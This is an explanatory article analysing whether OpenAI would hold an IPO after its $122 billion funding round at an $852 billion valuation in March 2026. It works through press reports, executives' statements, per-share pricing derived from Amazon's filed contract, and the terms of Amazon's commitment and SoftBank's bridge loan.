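# Expectations of an OpenAI IPO after its $852 billion valuation in March 2026

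## OpenAI, IPOs and what had been said about a listing before March 2026

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 31 March 2026 it closed a private funding round of $122 billion, which valued it at $852 billion. Many investors and journalists expected it to hold an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public and lists them on a stock exchange, by the end of the year. OpenAI had announced no plan for one. It filed draft papers in June 2026, but the expected date then moved to 2027, and the company was still private in early December.

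Expectations of an OpenAI IPO had grown for nearly two years before the March 2026 round, following a change in the company's legal form, remarks by chief executive Sam Altman and chief financial officer Sarah Friar, and a few press reports based on unnamed sources.

### From private rounds to a stock exchange

A young technology company usually raises money in rounds, issuing new shares to a fairly small group of investors at a negotiated price. The post-money valuation is that price times all the company's shares, including the new ones. The pre-money valuation excludes the new money, so OpenAI's in March 2026 was $730 billion ($852 billion less $122 billion). A listed company instead has a market capitalisation, which is the share price on the exchange times the number of shares outstanding, and it changes with each day's trading. Private investors also tend to get preferred stock, which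 carries rights that common stock lacks, such as a claim to repayment before other shareholders if the company fails. Preferred stock usually converts to common stock at an IPO.

To list in the United States, a company hires lawyers, auditors and underwriters, which are the banks that price the offering and sell the shares. Together they write a registration document called an S-1 for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. It contains audited accounts and lists the risks, the main shareholders and the intended uses of the money. The company may at first submit drafts confidentially, and it revises them in response to the SEC's comments. Once the S-1 is public, executives present the business to large investors, and the underwriters collect orders. The company and its banks use those orders to set a price, normally the evening before trading starts. The banks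 then typically buy the shares at a small discount to that price and resell them to the investors whose orders they accepted.

The first trade on the exchange can be well above or below the offer price. Most employees and earlier investors cannot sell at first because they have signed lock-up agreements, which typically bar sales for about 180 days. The free float, the shares that can be freely traded, is therefore small at the start.

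Companies list mainly to raise money. Friar said in January 2025 that a listing could also open up kinds of borrowing, such as structured debt, that would make capital cheaper (Ghaffary and Volpicelli, *OpenAI CFO calls Musk legal challenge competitive ‘lawfare’*, 2025). A listed company can also pay for acquisitions in its own shares. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, added that staff are less likely to leave when they will soon be able to sell their shares. US law also eventually pushes large private companies towards disclosure. Once a class of shares has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited (broadly, wealthy or professional) investors, all but the smallest companies must publish regular reports much as listed ones do. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count towards the limit.

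A listing would also bring more disclosure and more short-term pressure. Listed companies report every quarter, and their shareholders can sell as soon as they dislike a result. OpenAI would have to publish how much cash it was spending, and Nolan noted that it might also have to disclose more about the risks of its products while it faced lawsuits over psychological harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT. In the January interview, Friar worried that a listing could push the company towards pleasing investors while it still needed huge sums to develop new models. She said an IPO was "always a potential station on the journey", but she did not want to make it the destination.

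### OpenAI's corporate form

OpenAI could not have listed in its original form, because its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shares to sell. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, kept control of it and capped its investors' returns. In June 2024 Holmes, Mascarenhas and colleagues reported for the technology news site The Information that Altman had told shareholders OpenAI might become a for-profit company outside the nonprofit's control. They pointed out that such a change could lead to an IPO. OpenAI's private valuation was then $86 billion.

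Elon Musk, a co-founder who had since started a rival AI company, sued to stop the plan, and former employees and nonprofit leaders appealed to regulators, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) recounts. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the idea of ending the nonprofit's control. The revised plan took effect on 28 October 2025, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under it, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders.

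According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group after the restructuring, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, and the agreements with the attorneys general also gave it a veto over the release of new models, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. Unless OpenAI changed these rules, anyone who bought its shares on an exchange would get a stake in the profits but no power to choose the board.

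The change in OpenAI's shares made a listing possible. Every holder now owned the same conventional stock, with no cap on its gains, which public investors know how to value. Friar had linked the new structure to an IPO five months earlier, at a conference in Dublin. Reuters' *OpenAI CFO says new structure opens door to potential future IPO* quotes her as saying that a public benefit corporation "gets us to an IPO-able event", though she immediately asked the audience not to tweet that she had announced one. She also said that both the company and the market would have to be ready for any IPO, and for her the company's readiness included some predictability in its results. The new legal form removed an obstacle to a listing but met neither condition. It also had a precedent among listed companies, since the insurer Lemonade had gone public as a public benefit corporation in 2020.

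### The reports of October 2025

On the day of the restructuring, Altman said on a livestream that an IPO was "the most likely path for us, given the capital needs that we'll have". This was the firmest on-the-record statement anyone at OpenAI made about a listing in 2025, but he gave no date.

Within two days, Reuters' *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI was preparing an offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion, twice its $500 billion valuation at the time. Some of them said the company was considering filing as early as the second half of 2026 and had discussed raising at least $60 billion. Raising $60 billion at a $1 trillion valuation would mean selling about 6% of the company.

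The sources said Friar had told associates that OpenAI was aiming to list in 2027, though some advisers thought late 2026 was possible. A filing in the second half of 2026 would fit either date, since several months usually pass between the first draft of an S-1 and the first trade. The sources also warned that the talks were at an early stage and that the figures and timing could change.

"An IPO is not our focus," an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters, and so the company could not have set a date. The spokesperson did not deny that OpenAI was preparing for an IPO, and such a denial would have been hard to reconcile with Altman's livestream. Friar similarly said on 5 November, at a conference held by The Wall Street Journal, that an IPO was "not on the cards right now", according to the fuller quotation in NDTV's *IPO Not On The Cards*. Lamba (2025), in *OpenAI is not working on an IPO yet,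 CFO says*, reported her adding that the restructuring did not signal an imminent listing. These statements are consistent with a target of 2027.

Altman sounded unenthusiastic about running a listed company. Fortune (2025) quoted him in November as saying there were "not many times" when he wished OpenAI were public. Asked on a podcast in December whether he looked forward to being a public-company chief executive, he answered "0%", as Rogelberg reported in *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO* (2025). This widely reported answer is poor evidence about the company's plans, because in the same conversation Altman said that OpenAI needed "lots of capital", that it would eventually exceed the legal limits on shareholder numbers, and that he did not know whether it would list in 2026.

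### The fourth quarter of 2026

On 29 January 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter of that year, earlier than previously expected, and had begun informal talks with Wall Street banks. One reason was that IPOs were picking up after a slow period and bankers hoped for a very good year, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team*. Another was competition from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had told investors that it might break even in 2028, Nolan wrote, whereas OpenAI expected no profit until 2030. Few listed companies worked only on AI, so Nolan thought that by listing first OpenAI might attract most of the money that investors, especially small ones, wanted to put into such a company.

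The Journal also reported that OpenAI had hired two finance executives, Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer and Cynthia Gaylor to oversee investor relations. Friar later announced both appointments in a LinkedIn post, which CFO Dive quoted. The purpose of the hires is less certain. Friar spoke of the scale at which OpenAI was operating, not of an IPO, and a private company with hundreds of billions of dollars in shares to account for also needs such executives.

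Altman came closest to endorsing a listing on 27 February, the day OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of its new round. On CNBC (2026), Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him whether other investors had conditions like those on part of Amazon's money, and mentioned speculation that all of them wanted an eventual IPO. Altman described no conditions but said, "We are open to going public at the right time." He said a listing would bring more access to capital, and that if AI companies became as important as he expected, he wanted all investors to be able to own part of them. He acknowledged that some existing investors were keen on a listing, but gave no date. When Sorkin asked about future fundraising, Altman said OpenAI would probably need more capital and that he did not know what form it would take.

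In March, The Information reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had picked two law firms, Cooley and Wachtell Lipton Rosen & Katz, to prepare for an IPO that could come as soon as that year. Companies usually choose lawyers before they appoint banks, so this was an early step, though more concrete than informal talks. The choice of Wachtell alone would have been weak evidence of an IPO, because the firm had long been OpenAI's outside counsel and also worked on the private round, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Turns to Wachtell for Latest Fundraising Round* (2026) shows. On 17 March CNBC reported, citing a single unnamed source, that the IPO could come by the fourth quarter but that the timing could change. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications* repeated CNBC's report.

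By then many outlets had reported the fourth-quarter date, which made it look better supported than it was. Nolan, PYMNTS and CFO Dive all took it from the Journal. The original reports relied on the Journal's sources, CNBC's one source and the people who spoke to The Information, and an outsider cannot tell whether these were different people. They may well have been right about what OpenAI intended at the time, but a plan to list in nine months depends on market conditions when the time comes, as Friar had said in Dublin.

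Friar returned to that point on CNBC on 24 March. According to index.vn's summary of the interview, she said that OpenAI was beginning to prepare for the public markets, and that the new round lowered the risk of being ready when the market was not. This went further than "not on the cards", because a named executive was confirming preparation. Her remarks also contained a reason to wait, since a company with $120 billion of fresh commitments can wait out a bad market.

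The Decoder's *OpenAI expands its record funding round to over $120 billion* said the round "could be" OpenAI's last private one before an IPO, though Altman had left the form of any later financing open only weeks before. heise online's *OpenAI Before the IPO*, from early 2026, argued that OpenAI had little choice but to list, and took Altman's remark about shareholder limits to mean that private funding was running out. That reading is doubtful because the limits in US law concern how many people hold the shares, not how much money private investors have left. Those investors were about to supply the largest private round on record.

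When the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI (2026) published a long announcement about its revenue, users, computing capacity and new shareholders, including individuals who had invested more than $3 billion through banks. The announcement did not mention an IPO or a listing. US securities rules restrict how a company may promote its shares ahead of a registered offering, and they protect earlier publicity only if it doesn't mention the offering, so OpenAI might have left out an IPO even if it was planning one. However, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that, under the terms of the round, $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

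## What the $852 billion price meant for a listing

OpenAI raised its $122 billion in two stages. On 27 February 2026 it announced $110 billion from three companies, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Financial firms and individuals supplied the other $12 billion by the end of March.

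The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026) compared the round with OpenAI's previous record, $40 billion in 2025, and with the $500 billion valuation at which shareholders sold existing shares in October. Excluding the new cash, OpenAI's valuation had risen 46% in about four months.

### How much of the money had arrived

OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", and most of it had not been paid when the round closed. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) reported that Nvidia and SoftBank each owed two more instalments of $10 billion, due on 1 July and 1 October. Amazon's last $35 billion depended on conditions such as an IPO before the end of 2028. SoftBank paid its first instalment on 1 April, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI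 Investments* (2026) quotes a quarterly report in which Amazon said it had invested $15 billion by the end of March. The table below assumes that Nvidia also paid its first $10 billion at the close and that the smaller investors paid in full.

| Investor | Committed | Paid by 1 April | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion, subject to conditions |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion, on fixed dates |
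| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion, on fixed dates |
| Institutions and individuals | $12 billion | $12 billion | none |
| Total | $122 billion | $47 billion | $75 billion |

On these assumptions, OpenAI had received about 39% of the round by the start of April, but the $852 billion valuation included every share it had agreed to sell. Counting only the shares that investors had paid for, the post-money valuation at the same price was $777 billion. If Amazon never paid its last $35 billion, the valuation would be $817 billion. The price per share is the same in all three cases, so it is a better starting point than the headline valuation for thinking about an IPO.

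According to Axios, institutions supplied $7 billion of the last $12 billion and individuals around $3 billion, which leaves about $2 billion unexplained. The institutions included T. Rowe Price, Fidelity and BlackRock, which run large funds that buy listed shares. Underwriters would probably approach the same firms in an IPO, so their purchases are some evidence that public investors would accept the price. But institutions and individuals together supplied only a tenth of the whole round.

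The three largest investors had other reasons to take part. Amazon was selling OpenAI cloud computing, and Nvidia was supplying the chips for its data centres. SoftBank was already a major shareholder, and expected to own about 13% of OpenAI for a total investment of $64.6 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). An investor that gains a large customer, or whose existing stake rises in value with the new price, may pay more than a fund that wants only the shares. The price is therefore weaker evidence of what stock market investors would pay, though it wasn't necessarily too high.

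### New kinds of shareholder

The round was the first in which OpenAI sold shares to individuals through banks. It had hoped to raise $1 billion from them and raised more than $3 billion, through JP Morgan, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and others, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Friar said the sale was a way to test demand from individual investors, which had been "really strong".

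That demand came from a narrow group, because the banks sold the shares in a private placement, which US rules largely limit to wealthy and professional investors. The $3 billion sold was only about 0.35% of the company at the round's price. After an IPO, anyone with a brokerage account can buy the shares on the exchange and sell them the same day.

The plan to put OpenAI shares into several exchange-traded funds run by ARK Invest, Cathie Wood's investment firm, would reach more people because small investors can buy these funds on a stock exchange. They would own OpenAI shares only indirectly, and each fund would have to estimate what its OpenAI shares were worth because they have no market price. US rules also stop such a fund from putting more than 15% of its net assets into holdings it cannot sell quickly.

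Friar told Axios that OpenAI was thinking about access to "the economic upside" of AI as well as to the technology. An IPO would serve that aim much better than either of these steps. investingLive (2026), a financial news site, interpreted the wider ownership as preparation for a listing later in 2026, but cautioned that the listing was not a settled plan. The same steps would also suit a company that wanted to delay an IPO, since they let some outsiders invest without one.

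On the same day, OpenAI announced a larger credit facility of about $4.7 billion from eleven banks. It can borrow from the facility as needed, and had borrowed nothing at the close. The facility is separate from the $122 billion and creates no new shareholders. Several of the lenders also underwrite IPOs. Banks often lend to a company partly to win that work later, but they may do so years before it lists.

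### The price of one share

OpenAI's announcements gave no price per share, but the contract that Amazon filed with the SEC contains enough to work it out. In Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the company agreed to pay $34,999,999,447.98 for 50,895,254 shares of Series C preferred stock, the class that OpenAI sold in this round:

$34,999,999,447.98 ÷ 50,895,254 = about $687.69 a share

The 21,812,252 shares that Amazon bought first, for $15 billion, work out at the same price. Dividing the valuation by it gives the number of shares behind the headline:

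$852 billion ÷ $687.69 = about 1.24 billion shares

About 1.06 billion of these shares correspond to the $730 billion pre-money valuation, and 177 million are new shares, including those not yet paid for. The total probably also includes employees' stock options and other rights to shares, because investors usually count these when they negotiate a price.

The new shares reduced existing shareholders' percentages. In February, OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at more than $180 billion. That is a little over 21% of $852 billion, compared with the 26% the Foundation held after the restructuring. An IPO would reduce the Foundation's percentage again.

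Suppose OpenAI then raised $60 billion, the minimum in the Reuters report of October 2025, by selling new shares at a pre-money valuation of $1 trillion. With 1.24 billion shares already counted, the offer price would be about $807. OpenAI would have to sell about 74 million new shares, or 5.7% of the enlarged company, which would be worth $1.06 trillion at that price. Shares bought in the March round would be worth 17% more than investors paid for them. The table repeats this calculation for other valuations, always with $60 billion raised.

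| Pre-money valuation at IPO | Price per share | New shares | Part of company sold | Value after IPO | Change from March price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 billion | $565 | 106 million | 7.9% | $760 billion | −18% |
| $852 billion | $688 | 87 million | 6.6% | $912 billion | 0% |
| $940 billion | $759 | 79 million | 6.0% | $1 trillion | +10% |
| $1 trillion | $807 | 74 million | 5.7% | $1.06 trillion | +17% |

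A company's headline valuation can therefore rise while its share price falls. If OpenAI raised $60 billion and its market capitalisation came to $900 billion, each share would be worth about 1% less than in March, because $60 billion of the total would be cash from the new buyers. Many reports would still call the result an increase on $852 billion. The company would need a market capitalisation of $912 billion to match the March share price.

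In October 2025, $1 trillion was twice OpenAI's valuation, so a listing at that level would have brought existing shareholders a very large gain. The March 2026 round had already given them most of that gain on paper.

### Why a post-money valuation does not predict market capitalisation

Market capitalisation is calculated from identical shares, but a post-money valuation applies the price of the newest preferred stock to every share, including common stock that lacks the same protections.

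Those protections matter most when a company does badly. Suppose another company bought OpenAI for $400 billion after all the March investors had paid. Divided equally among 1.24 billion shares, that would be about $323 each. If the Series C investors had the right to be repaid first, they would get back their full $122 billion, or $687.69 a share, and everyone else would get about $262 a share. A share with that right is worth more than one without it, but the $852 billion valuation was calculated using the same price for both.

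*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimates how much this inflates the valuations of 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev took the rights of each class of shares from legal filings and modelled what each class would receive if the company later listed, was sold or failed. They assumed that the latest investors had paid a fair price for their own shares, used that price to value every other class, and added the values together.

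Gornall and Strebulaev report that companies' post-money valuations were on average 48% above the fair values they calculated, and that 14 companies had a reported valuation more than double the fair one. Common shares were overvalued by 56%. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

An overstatement of 48% would put OpenAI's fair value at about $576 billion, but the study is not a good reason to adopt that figure. The 48% is an average, and it depends on how generous the companies had been to their latest investors. About 15% had guaranteed those investors a return at an IPO, 24% had let them veto an IPO at a lower price, and 30% had promised to repay them before all other shareholders. Amazon's contract leaves most of the rights of Series C stock to a separate certificate, and it does not show whether they include any of these three protections. If the stock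 carries only an ordinary right to repayment, the overstatement would probably be smaller. It would also shrink as a successful IPO became more likely, because investors would then be less likely to need the protection.

Most of this difference disappears at an IPO. SoftBank said that its preferred shares would convert automatically into common shares on a listing. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon would receive common stock at the same effective price if it completed its purchase after the listing. Once all shareholders hold the same kind of share, one price can properly apply to every share. The Series C investors lose their protection on conversion, so other shareholders no longer rank behind them if the company fails, but the conversion does not make the company more valuable.

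Even with identical shares, the post-money valuation and the market capitalisation would differ, because a listed share's price changes with trading, while the March price stayed fixed until the next deal. In the $1 trillion example, a 10% fall in the share price would remove $106 billion from the market capitalisation, more than the whole IPO would have raised. Published market capitalisations also usually exclude employees' unexercised options, so the figure could be lower than under the post-money method even at the same share price.

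### Whether the round made an IPO less urgent

Friar argued for patience on the investment podcast All-In, in an episode that Shortform's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on IPO, AI Rivalries, New Device* (2026) dates to 2 June. She pointed out that the largest IPO to date, by the oil company Saudi Aramco, had raised about $30 billion. Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* quotes her as calling an IPO "just another way to fundraise" and saying OpenAI had raised the $122 billion to give itself "maximum flexibility".

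The comparison slightly favors OpenAI because Aramco's investors paid at the time of the offering, while OpenAI was still waiting for most of its money. But the roughly $47 billion OpenAI had received by 1 April was also more than Aramco raised, though SpaceX was by then preparing a larger IPO. If Nvidia and SoftBank kept to their schedule, OpenAI would have collected about $87 billion by 1 October without listing. SoftBank paid its second instalment on 1 July, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). A $60 billion IPO in the fourth quarter would have raised less than these private payments, so OpenAI did not need to rush one in 2026 to make up for a lack of private funding.

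The money did not necessarily remove the need for an IPO, because OpenAI's spending plans had grown too. The Decoder noted that the $110 billion announced in February almost exactly matched the $111 billion OpenAI had just added to its cash-burn forecast. That left the earlier, already large requirement to be funded from elsewhere. The round gave OpenAI more time, but how much depended on whether the company kept to its forecasts.

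Another private round of this size would also be hard to arrange. Three companies had supplied 90% of the money, so OpenAI would have to persuade them to invest again or find others able to invest tens of billions of dollars. Listing on a stock exchange gives a company access to far more investors, and it can sell them more shares after the IPO.

Private funding also did little for OpenAI's ability to borrow. Friar said on the podcast that OpenAI was not yet "an investment grade type of entity", meaning one that lenders consider safe enough for cheap loans. It relied instead on cloud companies to build data centres and charge it for using them. If OpenAI listed, its published accounts and traded share price would help lenders assess it, though a listing would not by itself earn it a good credit rating. In January 2025, Friar had given cheaper borrowing as a reason to list.

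Her comments after the round were consistent with OpenAI preparing to list without committing to a date. On CNBC in April, she declined to discuss timing but said it was "good hygiene" for a business of OpenAI's size to "look and feel and act" like a public company.

### The March price as a floor

The round could also make a listing harder by setting a price that the IPO would have to beat. Investors who had paid $687.69 a share would not want an IPO at $600, and a lower price would suggest to new buyers that the company's prospects had worsened. Employees would see their shares lose value just before they could sell them.

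As far as the published terms show, this floor rested on expectations rather than a contract. Gornall and Strebulaev found vetoes and guarantees at other companies that can block a listing below the last private price or make it expensive. SoftBank's summary of its terms, by contrast, mentions no minimum price for the automatic conversion of its shares. Companies sometimes list for less than private investors paid. The grocery delivery company Instacart went public in 2023 at about $10 billion, after a private valuation of $39 billion two years earlier.

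One clause in Amazon's contract could still make a low price costly for other shareholders. If the other Series C investors were entitled to extra shares because OpenAI had issued stock too cheaply, Amazon would get the same adjustment on the shares it had yet to buy. The contract does not give the formula. Under the strictest kind, a "full ratchet", investors receive enough extra shares to make up their whole loss. In the example of an IPO at $700 billion, a full ratchet would protect the March investors' full $122 billion and lower the offer price from $565 to about $545, at the other shareholders' expense. Most such clauses are milder and spread the loss between old and new investors.

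The higher the private price, the more of the company's growth has already gone to private investors, and the more optimistic an IPO buyer has to be. The technology writer M.G. Siegler argued that the other large technology companies had much more room to grow when they listed than OpenAI would have at $1 trillion, a value that would place it just outside the world's ten largest companies. In the example above, someone who paid $807 a share would double their money only if OpenAI's value reached about $2.1 trillion, or more if it issued further shares in the meantime.

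The cash allowed OpenAI to wait if the stock market offered less than $687.69 a share, and the floor gave it a reason to. The same terms favoured listing in a strong market. An IPO at $1 trillion would have raised $60 billion from new shareholders. It would also have obliged Amazon to provide its remaining $35 billion, if Amazon had not already done so and its other conditions were met.

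## Amazon's and SoftBank's financing terms as signs of a listing

Two deals behind the March round could be completed without an IPO, although both looked like evidence that OpenAI would list soon. Amazon was holding back $35 billion that it would have to pay if OpenAI went public. SoftBank had arranged to borrow up to $40 billion for just under a year, mainly to buy shares that had no public market. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI was still private, but Amazon had paid in full and SoftBank had scheduled the repayment of its loan.

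### When Amazon had to pay

Amazon's first $15 billion, due on 31 March, did not depend on an IPO. The terms for the other $35 billion are in the equity commitment letter, which Amazon published with several passages redacted. The letter lists three ways this money can become payable.

| What starts the purchase | When Amazon pays | How much it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon chooses to buy | On the sixth business day after it notifies OpenAI | As many of the remaining shares as it likes |
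| A "Mandatory Funding Event" (definition redacted) | Five business days after OpenAI notifies it | All the remaining shares |
| OpenAI plans to list | Four weeks after OpenAI notifies it, or five business days after the S-1 becomes public, whichever is later | All the remaining shares |

Under the listing route, OpenAI had to file a confidential S-1 before notifying Amazon, and it had to give that notice at least six weeks before its expected listing date. A confidential filing did not by itself oblige Amazon to pay anything.

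Suppose OpenAI had expected to list on 1 December 2026. It would have had to notify Amazon by 20 October, which would have put one deadline four weeks later, on 17 November. If the S-1 had become public on 2 November, the other deadline would have been 9 November. The later deadline would have applied, so OpenAI would have received its $35 billion on 17 November, two weeks before its shares started trading.

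That is a better deal for OpenAI than the summary in Amazon's report to the SEC suggests. The summary ties the obligation to OpenAI "consummating" a listing, but under the letter the money would normally arrive earlier. The published text doesn't require OpenAI to return it if the IPO then falls through.

Amazon could still refuse to pay if, for example, OpenAI was insolvent, had agreed to sell itself or lacked a necessary regulatory approval. Other conditions concern the companies' commercial agreements and a "Specified Event", but Amazon redacted the details of both. If a missing approval or a Specified Event delayed the purchase until after the listing, Amazon would buy common stock instead, still at $687.69 a share.

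Amazon's gain or loss from that fixed price would depend on the IPO's offer price. At $807 a share, which corresponds to a $1 trillion valuation before new money, Amazon would pay about $6 billion less than market value for the 50.9 million shares. At $565, which corresponds to a $700 billion valuation, it would pay about $6 billion more than market value.

The commitment was to lapse on 31 December 2028. It would end sooner if the companies terminated their collaboration agreement, which they have not published, according to the news site GeekWire. It would also end 12 months after a listing if a Specified Event had begun before the listing and was still unresolved. OpenAI could therefore go public and never receive the $35 billion.

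The letter gave OpenAI a reason to list, since $35 billion is more than half of the $60 billion it had reportedly discussed raising in an IPO. But OpenAI never promised to list, and under the published terms the only penalty for staying private is the possible loss of Amazon's money. The end date allows for a listing in 2026, 2027 or 2028, so the letter is no more evidence for the fourth-quarter date reported in the press than for a later one.

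SoftBank's share purchase contained a similar provision. According to SoftBank Group, its July and October instalments could come earlier if OpenAI listed. The last instalment was due on 1 October 2026, so the clause could matter only if OpenAI listed before then, earlier than the press reports suggested. The clause looks like a lawyers' precaution, and the listing clause in Amazon's letter may have been partly a precaution too.

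### Whether the other trigger was AGI

In February, The Information reported that the conditions on Amazon's $35 billion could include OpenAI going public or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. GeekWire noted that The Verge and other outlets had speculated about similar conditions. The published documents neither confirm nor rule this out. Amazon's report to the SEC mentions only "specified milestones", and the definition of the Mandatory Funding Event in the letter is blank.

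Altman seemed to deny that Amazon's deal had an AGI clause when he spoke on CNBC the day it was announced. GeekWire quotes him as saying, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and takes this as a sign that there was no such clause. But Altman was talking about agreements that end at AGI, and OpenAI's older agreement with Microsoft has an AGI clause. An AGI milestone in Amazon's letter would have started a payment, so he could have agreed to one without contradicting himself.

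According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon said in February that the $35 billion would follow within months, "when certain conditions are met". If the only possible conditions were an IPO or AGI, Amazon must have expected one of them within months. At least one of the milestones was probably more ordinary, such as a product or revenue target, though this is a guess. Amazon's statement still gave some support to expectations of an early IPO, because a listing was the only trigger the companies had named.

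### How Amazon paid without a listing

On 31 July Amazon disclosed in an SEC filing that it had paid the full $50 billion, though OpenAI had not listed. PYMNTS reported that after the first $15 billion, Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June.

Accounts differ on why Amazon made the payment. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reported that Amazon had not given a reason. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reported that the filing did not specify which milestones had released the money. This implies that milestones did release it, but Amazon had the right to buy the shares at any time.

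The letter makes it unlikely that Amazon paid under the listing route. OpenAI had filed a confidential S-1 in June, so it could have notified Amazon of a planned listing. But it had not published an S-1, and payment under that route could not have been due until it did, so Amazon would have had to agree to pay early.

The two instalments fit a voluntary purchase well, because Amazon could buy any portion of the shares at any time, while a Mandatory Funding Event would normally have required it to buy all of them at once. But the letter let Amazon split a mandatory purchase if the law allowed only part of it to go ahead, and the redacted part of the sentence about the mandatory purchase might also have permitted instalments.

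On the other hand, Amazon had little financial reason to pay before it had to. It could buy at $687.69 a share until the end of 2028, even if OpenAI's value rose. By waiting, it would have kept its cash, and it might never have had to pay. It may have had commercial reasons to pay early, since OpenAI had agreed to spend another $100 billion over eight years with Amazon's cloud business and needed money to do so. The public record does not show whether OpenAI met a milestone or Amazon chose to pay.

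The answer hardly matters to the question of a listing, because once Amazon had paid its $35 billion, OpenAI no longer had the incentive of collecting that money by going public. The payment also strengthened OpenAI's position as a private company. If Nvidia and SoftBank paid on schedule, OpenAI would have the full $122 billion by 1 October, instead of the $87 billion it could count on without Amazon's final payment.

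### The case for reading SoftBank's loan as a bet on an IPO

On 27 March, four days before the round closed, SoftBank signed a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to repay from later financing or asset sales. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) names five lenders: JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and the Japanese banks Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG. SoftBank could borrow up to $40 billion, pledged no collateral and had to repay by 25 March 2027. It planned to spend $30 billion on OpenAI shares and the rest on general purposes. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Seeks Record Loan of Up to $40 Billion for OpenAI Stake* (2026), published while the loan was under negotiation, described it as SoftBank's largest ever loan denominated only in dollars.

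Such a loan seems to make more sense if the lenders expected OpenAI to list within the year. S&P rated SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade, and had changed its outlook to negative on 2 March because of the new OpenAI investment. It put SoftBank's debt at 33% of the value of its investments and thought the deal could raise that figure by four percentage points, past the 35% at which a downgrade becomes likely. Banks were lending a record unsecured sum to a borrower with worsening credit so that it could buy shares with no public market. An IPO before March 2027 would have given those shares a market price and given SoftBank an obvious way to raise cash.

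The Motley Fool's July article *Sam Altman Is Waiting for a $1 Trillion OpenAI Valuation* said SoftBank wanted OpenAI to list on schedule so that it could sell some of its shares and repay the loan. The Next Web's *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (2026) similarly linked the loan to the IPO when SoftBank's share price fell on reports that the listing might slip to 2027.

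The dates do not fit this argument well. Under a standard 180-day lock-up, OpenAI would have had to list by 26 September 2026, before the fourth quarter began, for SoftBank to be free to sell by 25 March 2027. An IPO in November or December could still have helped, because SoftBank might have sold some shares in the offering itself or borrowed against the rest more cheaply. But SoftBank could not have counted on selling a large part of its stake on the exchange in time.

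### What the lenders were expecting

Bridge loans commonly last about a year, whatever the borrower is buying. IFR's *SoftBank lines up mammoth loan for OpenAI deal* (2026), an article in a capital markets trade publication, reports that SoftBank took a $15 billion one-year loan in April 2025 for its investments in OpenAI and the chip designer Ampere. OpenAI had not yet completed the restructuring that made a listing possible, so the lenders can hardly have been relying on an IPO. The debt news service 9fin reported that SoftBank would use some of the new loan to repay part of the 2025 loan.

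In mid-March, before SoftBank signed the bridge loan, a loans banker in Hong Kong told IFR that they expected "a near-term takeout through bonds or term loans", meaning that SoftBank would replace the loan with longer-term debt. The banker mentioned OpenAI's "path toward an IPO or further equity rounds" as something that might help SoftBank raise money on its other assets.

A second banker, in Tokyo, said that investment banks might accept poor terms on the loan to win a role in a later IPO, but that the loan was "a tough sell" to lenders with no such prospect. So some of the banks probably expected OpenAI to list eventually, but they didn't need an IPO by March 2027 to be repaid. Two unnamed bankers cannot speak for every lender, but they had inside knowledge of the loan, while the writers who linked it to an IPO mostly inferred the link from its due date.

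SoftBank's own statement supports the first banker. The company said it expected to repay the loan in stages, "through the utilization of existing assets and other financing measures", and did not mention an IPO. Those measures could include selling some of its OpenAI shares after a listing, since they were among its existing assets. But SoftBank had many other assets to sell or borrow against. S&P valued its whole portfolio at $320 billion, although SoftBank had already pledged part of it, including shares in the chip designer Arm, for earlier loans.

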